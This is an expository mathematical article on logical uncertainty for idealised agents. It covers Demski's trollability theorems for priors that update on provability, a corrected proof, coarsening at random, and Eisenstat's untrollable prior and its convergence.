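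Demski does not think the objection is fatal, since a decision theory could include such a link and treat it with special care. But if the design needs a link from proofs to beliefs anyway, it may not need GLS, because the link could change the agent's beliefs directly. The argument also assumed that a planner who approves of its later self's decisions must already have the matching conditional probabilities, and Demski later rejected this assumption too.

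Artemov's logic of proofs suggests a possible repair, which *Naturalistic Logical Updates* does not consider. The logic replaces □x with formulas of the form t:x, meaning "the particular proof t is a proof of x". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justification Logic*, terms like t are built from constants, which typically stand for the justification of axioms, and variables, which stand for unspecified justifications. One operation combines a proof s of A→B with a proof t of A into a proof s·t of B. Another turns a proof t of A into a proof that t proves A.

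Explicit proofs avoid the difficulty with Löb's theorem, because PA can prove t:x→x for any particular text t. If t is a proof of x, then PA proves x, and the implication follows. If t is not a proof of x, PA can prove that it is not by checking t line by line, and the implication holds because its premise is false. Löb's theorem applies to □x because □x means only that some proof exists, without providing one to check.

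An agent that finds a proof has seen its text t, so t:x is closer to what it has observed than □x is. Conditioning on t:x would make x certain, whoever wrote the text. But the agent would still have to be uncertain in advance whether some correct proofs are correct, although it could check any one of them in a finite time. If its prior gave probability 1 to t:x whenever t was a correct proof of x, then, since t:x→x is certain, every theorem would have probability 1 and every anti-theorem probability 0, which no computable assignment can achieve. The agent's design must therefore still link a successful check to a change of belief, though explicit proofs make this link much simpler.

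### Should an agent be updateless about mathematics?

The argument from planning was meant for agents that are updateless about logic, and researchers still disagree about whether agents should be. One difficulty is finding a suitable prior. The aim in Benson-Tilsen's *Open problem* is a "thin" logical prior, which a program can compute without picking up new logical facts, but which still contains enough information to predict the consequences of different policies. Avoiding new facts matters because an agent that updates on a calculation stops caring about worlds where the result was different, so its goals change. The GLS prior does well on the first requirement, since calculating it more precisely never brings in facts from arithmetic. It does badly on the second, because it treats most claims about what a program will do as opaque blocks.

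Logical inductors, which set probabilities by running a market among simple trading programs, have the opposite problem. Benson-Tilsen explains that the traders run for longer as time passes, so the market's prices come to reflect new calculations, and we can't use the later market to find what the prices would have been if one of those calculations had turned out differently. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* reports that removing the axioms doesn't help. The digits of π come from a very short program, so an inductor that sees the first part of the sequence soon predicts the rest, even without any indication that the subject is arithmetic.

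Since 2024 the discussion has focused more on whether full updatelessness is desirable at all. One worry comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses, but a crash is worst for both. A driver who works out that the other will go straight has a reason to swerve. Each driver may therefore want to commit to going straight before thinking about what the other will do, and if both do so, they crash. An updateless agent whose prior favours early commitment can commit in this way, and no amount of later thinking will make it swerve, even to avoid a crash.

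A simple alternative is to update on every calculation but remain updateless about observations. By its own standards, such an agent is never worse off for thinking clearly. It refuses to pay Omega over a digit of π, but defenders of this approach think such cases are rare. Critics reply that even if Omega's offer is rare, bargaining is common, and two parties who try to predict each other's reasoning can face the same choice between learning a fact and keeping a useful commitment.

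*Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes an intermediate approach, first put forward in 2023, that allows some changes to the prior without fully updating on evidence. Demski defended it in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) and returned to the subject in late 2025. The concern is that an updateless agent with a broad prior will probably never learn, because it will keep making sacrifices for strange possibilities that its observations have ruled out. A commenter on the defence asks whether this problem is specific to updateless agents, since an ordinary Bayesian who starts out fairly sure that a God will reward people after death for not eating apples will also avoid apples for life. In both cases, a more reasonable prior might solve the problem.

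*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when an agent would choose to keep its own properties as it modifies itself. Earlier work required agents to *prove* that their successors would behave well, and Löb's theorem was an obstacle to such proofs. Stuart Armstrong observed that agents who reason with probabilities do not face this obstacle. The paper sketches positive results for several versions of UDT.

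The bet on x after a proof of x→y does not depend on how this debate ends. Nobody in that example pays the agent for what it would have done in another world, so even an agent that updates on all its calculations has a reason to want its later beliefs to match its earlier conditional probabilities. Another compromise proposed in the debate would let the agent stay updateless for a while but require it to update on each fact eventually. Such an agent could pay Omega at first and still learn from its proofs in the long run, but it too would need to know which event to condition on when it updates.

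## Does updating on provability prevent manipulation?

In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski shows that the source can still manipulate an agent that updates on provability, by targeting the agent's belief about whether PA refutes x. This works even though conditioning on □(x→y), unlike conditioning on x→y, can raise the probability of x as well as lower it.

If PA refutes x, it proves x→y for every y. An agent that suspects x is refutable therefore expects such implications to be provable. If PA does not refute x, a proof of x→y needs some other explanation, such as a proof of y by itself. When a source shows the agent one surprising implication after another, a refutation of x would explain them all, so the agent comes to believe that PA refutes x.

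### Halving the odds

Write ◊x for "PA does not refute x", which is short for ¬□¬x. Demski's Theorem 1 is about probability assignments that are computable, weakly non-dogmatic and GLS-coherent, which means coherent with GLS when □ stands for provability in PA. If P is such an assignment and P(◊x) is strictly between 0 and 1, then PA has a theorem t for which

P(◊x | □t) / P(¬◊x | □t) ≤ ½ × P(◊x) / P(¬◊x).

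As with direct updates, t is an implication x→y whose consequence y is itself a theorem. When the agent conditions on □(x→y), it keeps every situation where PA refutes x, because PA proves the implication in all of them. It keeps only some of the situations where PA does not refute x. The new odds of ◊x are therefore

P(□(x→y) | ◊x) × P(◊x) / P(¬◊x).

For example, let P(◊x) = 0.8 and P(□(x→y) | ◊x) = 0.5. When the agent updates on □(x→y), it keeps all of the 0.2 probability that PA refutes x and half of the 0.8 probability that it does not. The odds of ◊x fall from 4:1 to 2:1, and its probability falls to 0.4/0.6, or about 0.667.

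The same calculation would not work for x itself. If x is false but PA does not refute it, PA may have no proof of x→y, so the update can discard situations where x is false as well as those where x is true.

The source can repeat the step because the new beliefs are still computable, GLS-coherent and weakly non-dogmatic, as the theorem requires. They remain weakly non-dogmatic because PA proves □t whenever it proves t. If s is another theorem of PA, then so is s ∧ □t. This conjunction therefore had positive probability before the update, so s has positive probability after it.

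### An error in the published proof

It remains to show that the source can always find a theorem y with P(□(x→y) | ◊x) at most 1/2. Demski's proof uses a lemma according to which some theorem y has P(◊y | ◊x) at most 1/2. That would be enough, because if PA proves x→y and does not refute x, it can't refute y either. So given ◊x, □(x→y) is no more probable than ◊y.

To prove the lemma, Demski considers a test that accepts a sentence s when P(◊s | ◊x) is above 1/2. This test can't separate theorems from anti-theorems. If it rejects a theorem, that theorem is the y we want. Otherwise it must accept an anti-theorem c, so P(□¬c | ◊x) is below 1/2. Demski concludes that P(◊¬c | ◊x) is also at most 1/2 and that the theorem ¬c can therefore serve as y.

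This last step reverses an inequality. In GLS, □¬c implies ◊¬c, because PA does not refute anything it proves. The converse fails because PA may neither prove nor refute a sentence. So ◊¬c is at least as probable as □¬c, and a low probability for □¬c does not limit how probable ◊¬c can be.

The lemma is false for some agents. One example is an agent that is 90% sure that PA proves only what GL guarantees, such as a∨¬a, and uses the GLS prior for the other 10%. This agent is badly wrong about PA, but its beliefs are computable, GLS-coherent and weakly non-dogmatic. In the 90% case, PA refutes very little, and in particular none of its own theorems, so P(◊y | ◊x) is at least 0.9 for every theorem y, which contradicts the lemma.

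Theorem 1 survives, however. The following argument is a reconstruction and does not appear in Demski's post. It applies the test to □(x→s) directly:

1. If PA does not refute x, it can't prove both x→s and x→¬s, because together they refute x. So P(□(x→s) | ◊x) and P(□(x→¬s) | ◊x) add up to at most 1.
2. Suppose that P(□(x→y) | ◊x) were above 1/2 for every theorem y. If c is an anti-theorem, then ¬c is a theorem, so P(□(x→¬c) | ◊x) would be above 1/2. By step 1, P(□(x→c) | ◊x) would be below 1/2.
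3. Comparing P(□(x→s) | ◊x) with 1/2 would then separate the theorems of PA from the anti-theorems, which no program can do. So some theorem y has P(□(x→y) | ◊x) at most 1/2.

As with direct updates, a program that only approximates the probabilities needs a small margin, and two rounds of the argument provide it. Each round supplies a theorem, y₁ and then y₂, with a value of at most 0.51. PA proves both x→y₁ and x→y₂ exactly when it proves x→(y₁ ∧ y₂), so this single theorem multiplies the odds of ◊x by at most 0.51², or about 0.26. (If the first update has already reduced the odds to zero, the source doesn't need a second.)

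The agent that violates the lemma is especially easy to manipulate. It finds almost any proof surprising, so proving a single implication that GL does not guarantee divides its odds of ◊x by at least nine.

The source can drive P(◊x) toward zero with any sequence of theorems whose factors on the odds multiply to zero, as Demski points out in a follow-up, *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* (2016). To bring P(◊x) from 0.8 to below 1%, it needs nine theorems that each halve the odds, or 57 that each multiply them by 0.9. Each theorem can even have less effect than the last. Factors of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on approach 1, but the first n of them multiply to 1/(n + 1), which goes to zero as n grows. Factors of 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on approach 1 too quickly for this to work, because their product never falls below 1/2.

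### From provability to belief in x

So far the source has changed only what the agent thinks PA refutes. This affects the agent's belief in x because GLS proves x→◊x, which means that if PA refutes x, then x is false. P(x) therefore can't exceed P(◊x), so lowering P(◊x) lowers an upper bound on P(x).

The ceiling can fall while P(x) rises. Suppose that P(◊x) = 0.8 and P(x) = 0.4 in the example above, and that the agent thinks a proof of x→y is much more likely if x is true than if x is false but irrefutable. Of the 0.6 probability that survives the update, x might then account for 0.32, in which case P(x) rises from 0.4 to about 0.53 while its ceiling drops from 0.8 to about 0.667. But the source can push the ceiling arbitrarily close to zero. After nine such updates the ceiling is 1/129, so P(x) is below 1% even if it rose after earlier updates.

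To raise P(x), the source applies the same method to ¬x. It shows the agent theorems of the form ¬x→y, all of which PA would prove if it proved x. This lowers the odds of ◊¬x, or "PA does not prove x", and raises the odds of □x. Since □x implies x, P(x) is at least P(□x), which the source can bring as close to 1 as it likes.

Demski states these results as two corollaries. A source can make P(x) arbitrarily low if P(◊x) is strictly between 0 and 1, and arbitrarily high if P(□x) is strictly between 0 and 1.

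The damage is in one way worse than under direct updating. If x is undecidable, then "PA refutes x" and "PA proves x" are both false, yet the source can make the agent almost certain of either one by showing it only theorems. The agent might then waste a lot of computing time searching for a refutation that doesn't exist. PA also can't prove ◊x, which would correct the mistake. A theory that fails to refute some sentence is consistent, so if PA proved ◊x, it would also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

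As with direct updates, the source has to withhold some consequences. A later proof of y undoes the effect of the implication, because □y already implies □(x→y).

### Beliefs that never settle

Demski's Theorem 2 combines the two pushes. Suppose an agent updates on □t₁, □t₂ and so on, where the list t₁, t₂, … eventually includes every theorem of PA. According to the theorem, a source can insert extra theorems into this list so that the agent's probability for some sentence never converges.

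The source's argument needs a sentence u that stays open to both pushes, meaning that P(□u) and P(□¬u) are positive at every stage. Demski proves by contradiction that such a sentence exists. If none did, then for every sentence s, the agent would eventually give probability zero to □s or to □¬s. Weak non-dogmatism prevents P(□s) from reaching zero if s is a theorem, and P(□¬s) from reaching zero if s is an anti-theorem. A program could therefore wait until one of the two reached zero, then answer "no" if it was P(□s) and "yes" if it was P(□¬s). It would always halt, answering "yes" for every theorem and "no" for every anti-theorem, which no program can do.

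The source doesn't need to identify which sentences stay open forever. In the n-th round, it takes the first n sentences that are still open to both pushes and moves the agent's belief in each one down and then up. Any sentence that stays open forever eventually enters the first n and stays there, so the agent's belief in it keeps falling and rising. In between, the source continues through the original list, so the agent still sees every theorem.

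Demski has the source halve the odds n times and then double them n times. This could fall short, because an earlier push in the other direction may have been much stronger than a doubling. A safer rule is to lower the probability of the sentence until it is below 1/n, and then raise it until it is above 1 − 1/n. The corollaries guarantee that each step takes finitely many theorems.

A more serious difficulty is that the proof requires a program that can recognise when a probability is exactly zero, which is not possible for every computable assignment. A program can calculate P(□s) to a thousand decimal places and find only zeros even when the true value is positive. The GLS prior avoids this problem because it gives probability zero only to sentences that GLS refutes, and a program can check whether GLS refutes a sentence. *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* explicitly makes the corresponding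 assumption that probabilities are positive unless coherence forces them to be zero.

We can see that the assumption matters from an artificial agent that is not in Demski's posts. It thinks that PA proves only what follows by GL from a finite list of statements, and it has a fixed series of longer and longer lists in mind. It gives the first list probability 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on. Every statement on the lists is in fact a theorem of PA, and every theorem appears sooner or later. (A program can construct the lists by running a theorem prover, and can keep extending each one until it is compatible with GLS.)

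This agent gives positive probability to □t for every theorem t, since some list contains t. But it gives probability zero to both □u and □¬u for every undecidable u, because no list of theorems yields either u or ¬u. This doesn't contradict recursive inseparability, because a program that examines the agent's beliefs can't distinguish these zeros from very small positive numbers.

For this agent, neither corollary applies to an undecidable sentence. When the agent learns □t, it rules out only the lists that are too short to yield t, so the source can only move it further along a fixed series. If the beliefs that go with the longer lists approach a limit, the agent's beliefs converge whatever order the theorems come in. This does not settle whether someone can arrange that for every sentence at once. The published proof establishes non-convergence only for priors like Demski's, not for every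 computable, GLS-coherent and weakly non-dogmatic assignment.

### Which sentences are exposed?

If an agent updates directly on theorems, a source can raise or lower the probability of any sentence whose probability is strictly between 0 and 1. If the agent updates on provability, whether the source can do either also depends on what the agent thinks PA can prove. The table assumes the agent is uncertain about x, and "may" means with probability strictly between 0 and 1.

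| What the agent believes about x | Guaranteed pushes when it updates on t | Guaranteed pushes when it updates on □t |
|---|---|---|
| PA may prove x and may refute it | up and down | up and down |
| PA may refute x but certainly does not prove it | up and down | down |
| PA may prove x but certainly does not refute it | up and down | up |
| PA certainly neither proves nor refutes x | up and down | none |

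Demski accordingly describes direct updating as "a little worse". The two updates differ in which situations they keep in full. When an agent conditions directly on ¬x→y, it keeps every situation where x is true, and these gain probability at the expense of the rest. When it conditions on □(¬x→y), it is sure to keep only the situations where PA proves x. If the agent is certain that PA does not prove x, the odds of □x are zero, and doubling them has no effect.

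Despite this protection, the source can sometimes drive the probability of a sentence towards 1 even when the agent is certain that PA does not prove it. Let a be the twin prime conjecture, and let x be the sentence "PA is consistent, and a". An agent with the GLS prior is certain that PA is consistent and that PA does not prove its own consistency. It is therefore certain that PA does not prove x, so the upward corollary does not apply to x. But since the agent is certain that PA is consistent, it must give x the same probability as a. As long as it thinks that PA may prove a, the source can drive the probability of a, and therefore of x, towards 1.

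For the GLS prior, most interesting conjectures belong in the first row anyway, because GLS rules out neither a proof nor a refutation of them. Such a conjecture can leave that row only if later theorems, together with GLS, rule out a proof or a refutation.

### Where does the fault lie?

Since both updates fail, Demski doubts that using □ or GLS is the main cause. He attributes the problem to representing beliefs by a computable probability assignment and changing them by Bayesian updates. He allows that details such as the choice between t and □t affect which sentences a source can manipulate, and that a mild variation might do much better.

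Both proofs use a computable assignment, which always leaves some theorems improbable, and an agent that conditions, which lets the effects of those theorems multiply without limit. Both also rely on one side of the question guaranteeing the evidence. If x is false, then x→y is certainly true, and if PA refutes x, then x→y is certainly provable. That side therefore loses nothing in the update, however improbable y is on the other side.

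Without such a guarantee, the source's method fails, even if the agent is still a computable Bayesian. Neither the falsity of x nor a refutation of x guarantees that x→y will be the next sentence someone shows the agent. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a computable prior of Eisenstat's that resists trolling because the agent conditions on which sentence it is shown next. So Demski's diagnosis was too broad, although he was right that the details might matter.

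At the time, Demski saw a conflict between resisting trolls and a form of reflective consistency, which requires an agent to approve of how its later self will change its beliefs. He argued from planning that an agent will want to rewrite itself if it responds to proofs with anything other than a Bayesian update. But adopting Bayesian updates on proofs makes the agent more vulnerable to trolls. This worried him, but not enough to abandon the approach, and he remarked that an agent that expects to gain from the change might not care about becoming easier to troll.

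The planner approves of an update that exposes it to manipulation because it judges the update by its own prior, which makes the troll's evidence very unlikely. If PA does not refute x, the planner gives a probability of at most 1/512 to all nine of the source's implications being provable, so it expects such a series to mislead it only rarely. This would be reasonable if the planner had chosen the nine implications in advance and then checked them. But the source chooses them after calculating which theorems the agent will find surprising, and there are always more such theorems to find.

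A planner that foresaw this would not endorse conditioning on □t alone. Its later self will change its mind because a source with its own aims has shown it t, and this event may be much more probable than □t would suggest. The conflict is therefore between resisting trolls and approving one particular update.

Demski soon came to doubt GLS-coherence as well. In *Questioning GLS-coherence*, posted in June 2016, he cites the trolling theorem as one of his reasons. GLS-coherence solves the two-update problem because the agent updates on a proof by ordinary conditioning, but he writes that it gives up essentially every other good property researchers had wanted from logical updates. He concludes that he had overrated the importance of making the update Bayesian.

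## What changes if the agent updates on which theorem it was shown, and when?

*All Mathematicians are Trollable* also records a different diagnosis, which someone at MIRI suggested to Demski: the agent goes wrong because it ignores where its information comes from. Suppose a friend shows you balls from a ball pit, and nearly all of them are red. The pit is probably mostly red if your friend picks blindly, but you have learned very little if your friend is looking for red balls. Similarly, an agent that expects a troll to produce one theorem after another against x has little reason to doubt x when they arrive. Demski had not yet found a good way to model this.

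### Conditioning on a report

Suppose a truthful source reports that the actual world w belongs to some set U. An agent that takes the source into account conditions on the event that the source made this report:

P(w | report) = P(w) × P(report | w) / P(report).

An agent that conditions only on U discards the worlds outside U and keeps the relative weights of the rest. It therefore ignores P(report | w), the probability that the source would make this report in world w.

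The Monty Hall puzzle shows the difference. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and there are goats behind the other two. You pick door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, must open one of the other doors and show you a goat. If the car is behind door 1, he can open either, and we assume he decides by tossing a fair coin. He opens door 3.

| Car is behind | Prior | Probability that the host opens door 3 | Given "the car is not behind door 3" | Given "the host opened door 3" |
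|---|---|---|---|---|
| door 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| door 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| door 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Switching to door 2 wins two times in three. You have learned that the car is not behind door 3, but also that the host chose to open door 3 when he might have opened door 2.

The right answer depends on how the host chooses which door to open. Suppose he opens door 3 with probability q when the car is behind door 1. Once he opens door 3, the probability that the car is behind door 1 is q/(1 + q). Conditioning only on "the car is not behind door 3" gives 1/2, which is correct only if q = 1, meaning that the host opens door 3 whenever he can. But if that host opens door 2, the car must be behind door 3, and conditioning only on "the car is not behind door 2" still gives 1/2. Conditioning only on the car's absence from the opened door therefore can't give the right answer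 for both doors, whatever the value of q.

Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, examine when the simple method works. They call the set of worlds the naive space, and the set of pairs of a world and a report the sophisticated space. Conditioning in the two spaces gives the same beliefs about the world exactly when, for each possible report U,

P(report U | w) is the same for every world w in U that has positive probability.

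The factor P(report | w) cancels out of Bayes' rule if it is the same for every world w in U. Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random (Heitjan and Rubin, 1991). The report is a "coarsening" because it gives a set that contains the world rather than the world itself. Under this condition, the agent learns nothing from the choice of U beyond the fact that U is true.

A source can fail this condition without being biased. In an example from *Robust Probability Updating* (2015), the outcome is a number from 1 to 6 and the possible reports are {1, 2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. If the outcome is 3 or 4, both reports are true and the source tosses a fair coin to choose between them. Suppose all six numbers are equally likely and the source reports {1, 2, 3, 4}. The simple method gives each of the four numbers a probability of 1/4. But 1 and 2 always lead to this report, while 3 and 4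 lead to it only half the time, so the correct probabilities are 1/3 each for 1 and 2 and 1/6 each for 3 and 4. No other rule for choosing between the reports satisfies the condition either.

Grünwald and Halpern show that coarsening at random is guaranteed only if the possible reports never overlap. Theorems do overlap, since any two are true together. Coarsening at random can still hold for overlapping reports if the source chooses a question without regard to the answer and then reports the answer, whatever it is. A source that picked a sentence s this way and truthfully announced s or ¬s would not mislead an agent that conditions on the announced sentence.

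A troll does the opposite. It finds out which of y₁ and ¬y₁ is a theorem, then announces that x implies it. Suppose the coin-flip agent, which gives x and y₁ independent probabilities of 1/2, knows that PA settles y₁. When the troll announces x→y₁, an agent that conditions only on the implication lowers the probability of x to 1/3. An agent that knows the troll's rule reasons that if y₁ were false, the troll would have announced x→¬y₁ instead. It concludes that y₁ is true and leaves the probability of x at 1/2, because x and y₁ are independent.

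This agent is safe because it knows the source's rule, but an agent usually won't know that rule. Grünwald and Halpern point out that people often don't know the probabilities in the sophisticated space, and sometimes can't even say what its elements are until they hear the report. A source of theorems could announce any of infinitely many sentences at each step, for any number of reasons. Eisenstat's solution is to have the agent assume the same very simple rule for every source.

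### The Eisenstat prior

Let μ be a fixed, computable probability distribution that gives every sentence of PA a positive probability. For example, μ might favour short sentences. Eisenstat's prior models a source that produces an infinite list of assertions as follows.

1. Draw a sentence at random from μ.
2. If it contradicts the sentences already on the list by propositional logic, discard it and draw again.
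3. Otherwise, add it to the list as the next assertion.
4. Go back to step 1, and continue forever.

The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that it appears anywhere on the list. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes this as just the Demski prior with a weaker consistency test. Eisenstat's contribution was to treat the order of the draws as the order in which the agent sees the sentences. When the agent sees a proof of t after n − 1 earlier assertions, it conditions on the n-th sentence on the list being t.

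Once the first n assertions are fixed, the same process generates the rest of the list by drawing sentences from μ and discarding any that contradict those n. Conditioning on "the n-th assertion is t" therefore gives the same beliefs about later assertions as adding t to the theory directly.

This removes the difference between adding an axiom and conditioning on it, which was the first form of the two-update problem. In the earlier example with a∨b, the probability of a is now 0.625 either way.

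A program can calculate the probabilities to any accuracy within a known time, as with the GLS prior, because each new assertion has some minimum chance of settling x. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* identifies this as the key difference from the Demski prior, whose exact version needs a halting oracle to check consistency.

### One prior and two events

The Eisenstat prior alone does not protect an agent from trolling. Suppose an agent has this prior, but when it sees a proof of t, it conditions only on t appearing *somewhere* on the list. Its probability assignment is computable, propositionally coherent and weakly non-dogmatic, so Garrabrant's theorem about direct updates applies and the agent is trollable.

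Every list that contains ¬x also eventually contains x→y, for any y. So ¬x still guarantees that this evidence will appear, but not that it will appear at a particular position, such as seventh.

If the agent conditions on positions, its beliefs have fixed limits. Call x open if neither x nor ¬x follows by propositional logic from the assertions so far. Then, whatever those assertions are,

μ(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ 1 − μ(¬x).

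To prove this, let c be the total weight under μ of all sentences consistent with the list so far. The next assertion is x with probability μ(x)/c, which is at least μ(x) because c is at most 1. If the next assertion is x, then x is on the list, so P(x) is at least μ(x). By the same argument, P(¬x) is at least μ(¬x), which gives the upper limit.

If μ(x) and μ(¬x) are both 0.05, then P(x) stays between 0.05 and 0.95 until the assertions settle x. The proof doesn't use what the source has shown or why, so these bounds hold even against the cleverest possible troll.

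### Running the troll again

We can repeat the earlier attack, in which the source proves that x implies one theorem after another. Let μ(x) and μ(¬x) be 0.05. Let y₁ to y₄₅ be unrelated theorems the agent has not yet seen, and let μ give 0.01 to each of them and to each of their negations. These weights add up to 1, so we assume all other sentences share a negligible weight. Before the source proves anything, each sentence and its negation are equally likely to come first, so x and the y's all have probability 1/2.

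Now the source proves x→y₁. Only four draws matter for x: x and ¬x with weight 0.05 each, and y₁ and ¬y₁ with weight 0.01 each. The first of these four to come up is

- x with probability 5/12, which makes x true,
- ¬x with probability 5/12, which makes x false,
- ¬y₁ with probability 1/12, which also makes x false, or
- y₁ with probability 1/12, which leaves x and ¬x equally likely.

P(x) is therefore 5/12 + 1/24, or about 0.458. The same method gives the last column of the table. The middle column is for an agent that has the same prior but conditions on the implications appearing somewhere on the list.

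| Theorems shown so far | P(x), given that they appear somewhere | P(x), given that they are the first assertions |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x→y₁ | 0.333 | 0.458 |
| x→y₁ and x→y₂ | 0.2 | 0.423 |
| x→y₁ to x→y₁₀ | 0.001 | 0.257 |
| x→y₁ to x→y₄₅ | about 3 × 10^−14 | 0.092 |

As in the a∨b example, the two columns differ because one update deletes the runs in which x is true and y₁ is false, while the other redirects many of them. If the agent conditions on x→y₁ appearing somewhere, the three remaining combinations of truth values each have probability 1/3. If it conditions on x→y₁ being the first assertion, the probabilities are 11/24 that both are true, 6/24 that only y₁ is true, and 7/24 that neither is. Coarsening at random would require these three probabilities to be equal, so it fails in Eisenstat's model.

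In the table, P(x) also stays far above its floor of 0.05, even after 45 implications. An implication x→y lowers P(x) only to the extent that ¬y might be drawn before x is settled, and here the negations of the y's have a total weight of 0.45. The source could push P(x) down to the floor only if nearly all the weight of μ that isn't on x or ¬x were on sentences that its implications make incompatible with x.

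The source also runs out of implications that can move P(x) much. If it now proves y₁ to y₄₅ themselves, the earlier implications become redundant and P(x) returns to 1/2. Any new implication then has to use a sentence with negligible weight, which the process will almost certainly not draw until long after it has settled x.

### Why the beliefs converge

The general proof of convergence, given in Demski's post, develops this last point. If the source eventually settles x, then P(x) becomes 0 or 1 and stays there. P(x) also converges if x stays open forever, as an undecidable sentence does when the source shows only theorems of PA. A comment on the post gives a cleaner version of the main step in this second case, which runs as follows for μ(x) = 0.05.

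1. Choose a finite set Φ of sentences that includes x and carries nearly all the weight of μ, so that the sentences outside Φ have a total weight of at most 0.0005. This is always possible because the weights add up to 1.
2. Start the process from any stage and count every draw, including the ones it discards. The chance that it draws a sentence outside Φ before it draws x is at most 0.0005/(0.05 + 0.0005), or about 1%. By the time it draws x, either it accepts x or an earlier draw has already ruled x out. So in at least 99% of runs, draws from Φ alone settle x.
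3. Whether the process accepts a draw from Φ depends only on which combinations of truth values for the sentences in Φ are still possible. There are finitely many combinations, and assertions can only eliminate them. After some stage N, therefore, the source never eliminates another.
4. Compare any two stages after N, using the same sequence of random draws for both. The draws settle x in the same way at both stages, except in the 1% of runs that leave Φ too early. The values of P(x) at the two stages therefore differ by at most about one percentage point.

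We can make the 1% as small as we like by enlarging Φ, so P(x) converges. In general, if the total weight of the sentences outside Φ is less than μ(x) × ε/2, the chance that x comes up before any of them is more than 1/(1 + ε/2), which is more than 1 − ε/2. Demski's own version builds Φ only from sentences that the source will never settle, so it needs a separate argument about the sentences outside Φ that the source has yet to settle. The comment doesn't need that argument because it chooses Φ by weight alone.

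No program can calculate N for every sentence when the source is working through all the theorems of PA. Such a program could decide whether PA proves any given x by waiting until stage N and checking whether x had been settled. The agent's beliefs do settle, but it can't know when they have.

The proof also shows that the order of the theorems does not affect the limit of P(x). The limit depends on which combinations of truth values the source ever eliminates, and that depends only on the set of sentences it eventually asserts. Two agents that share μ and read all the theorems of PA in different orders will converge to the same probability for every undecidable sentence, although they may disagree widely along the way. Under the direct update, we could guarantee this agreement only for finite lists.

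If the source eventually asserts every theorem of PA, the limit is also coherent with PA. Each theorem has probability 1 from the moment the agent sees it, and the agent's beliefs obey the laws of propositional probability throughout. So if PA proves ¬(φ ∧ ψ), the agent will eventually see that theorem, and from then on P(φ ∨ ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ). The agent needs no rule for quantifiers, because the source supplies their consequences one at a time.

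As an agent with the Eisenstat prior reads more theorems of PA, its probabilities approach the coherent assignment given by the full Demski prior with the axioms of PA. Once the source has asserted every theorem of PA, a draw is acceptable exactly when PA together with the earlier accepted draws does not refute it, which is the same test the full Demski prior uses.

### How much protection is this?

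The bounds μ(x) and 1 − μ(¬x) are useful only if μ(x) and μ(¬x) are reasonably large, and for nearly all sentences they are tiny. Since the weights under μ add up to 1, at most 100 sentences can have a weight of 0.01 or more. If μ is defined by choosing symbols at random from an alphabet of 30, a particular sentence of 100 symbols has a weight below 10^−147, so a guarantee that its probability won't fall below that weight has no practical value.

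The danger is practical as well as theoretical. Suppose we reduce μ(x) and μ(¬x) in the example from 0.05 to 0.00005 and leave the y's unchanged. The first ten implications now lower P(x) to about 0.001, roughly the same as under the trollable update. The source can then return P(x) to 1/2 by proving y₁ to y₁₀, and raise it to about 0.999 by proving ¬x→y₁₁ to ¬x→y₂₀. With 45 theorems, it can make four pushes of this size. The convergence theorem guarantees that the pushes will eventually become small, but a source with more theorems could make many large ones first.

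One answer is to choose μ with the important questions in mind. A designer who cares about ten conjectures could give each conjecture and each negation a weight of 0.04. This uses 0.8 of the total weight and keeps each conjecture's probability between 0.04 and 0.96 until that conjecture is settled. But arithmetic has many infinite families of similar sentences, such as φ(1), φ(2), and so on. Only finitely many sentences in a family can get a sizable weight, and there may be no mathematical reason to favor some over the others.

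Another objection is that the agent's model of its source is false and never improves. The agent is certain that the source will eventually assert either x or ¬x, for every sentence x. If x is undecidable and the source shows only theorems, it will never assert either. With μ(x) = μ(¬x) = 0.05, the agent still assigns a probability of at least 10% to the next assertion being x or ¬x, even after a thousand assertions without either. By its own prior, the chance of such a wait was at most 0.9^1000, or about 10^−46. A sensible observer would have concluded by then that the source was not drawing from μ, but the agent can't because it has no other hypothesis.

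This objection doesn't affect the bound or the convergence theorem, because neither assumes that the theorems really arrive at random. Both apply to an agent that *believes* they do, however the source actually chooses them. The agent's failure to learn about its source also helps protect it. Its floor for P(x) comes from the probability it gives to the next assertion being x. If it learned from experience that its source never asserts x or ¬x, that probability would shrink, and so would the floor.

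However, the false model weakens the case for conditioning on the assertion because it is the most complete description of the evidence. In the Monty Hall puzzle, conditioning on the report gives better answers because we know how the host behaves. An agent with the Eisenstat prior follows the same rule, but with an invented model of how its source of theorems behaves. It approves of its own future updates because they are ordinary conditioning on what it expects to observe, but that approval depends on expecting behavior that a real source of theorems will not show.

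The prior also fails to capture much of how mathematicians judge conjectures. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, the claim that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. They doubt it partly because it would imply so many things that seem unlikely. An agent with the Eisenstat prior becomes more doubtful of x when it learns that x has open consequences, but the size of the effect depends on how often μ produces the sentences involved, which may reflect little more than their length. In this model, whether x is true depends on which draws happen to come first, so a true conjecture cannot explain a pattern in the theorems the agent has already seen.

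This makes the agent a poor judge of generalisations. In the earlier toy example, where g is the claim that φ holds for every number, P(g) starts at about 0.29. It rises to 3/8 when the agent sees φ(1) and to 1/2 when it sees φ(2), and confirming a larger pool of cases would still leave it at 1/2. The agent treats its own proofs and a machine's reports as equally weak evidence for a generalisation, so Christiano's paradox does not arise in its original form.

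Even P(g) = 1/2 depends on μ giving g and ¬g the same weight. If μ gives more weight to shorter sentences and ¬g is one symbol longer than g, an agent with no other evidence will consider g more likely than ¬g just because it is shorter. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* avoids this by requiring μ to give every sentence and its negation equal weight.

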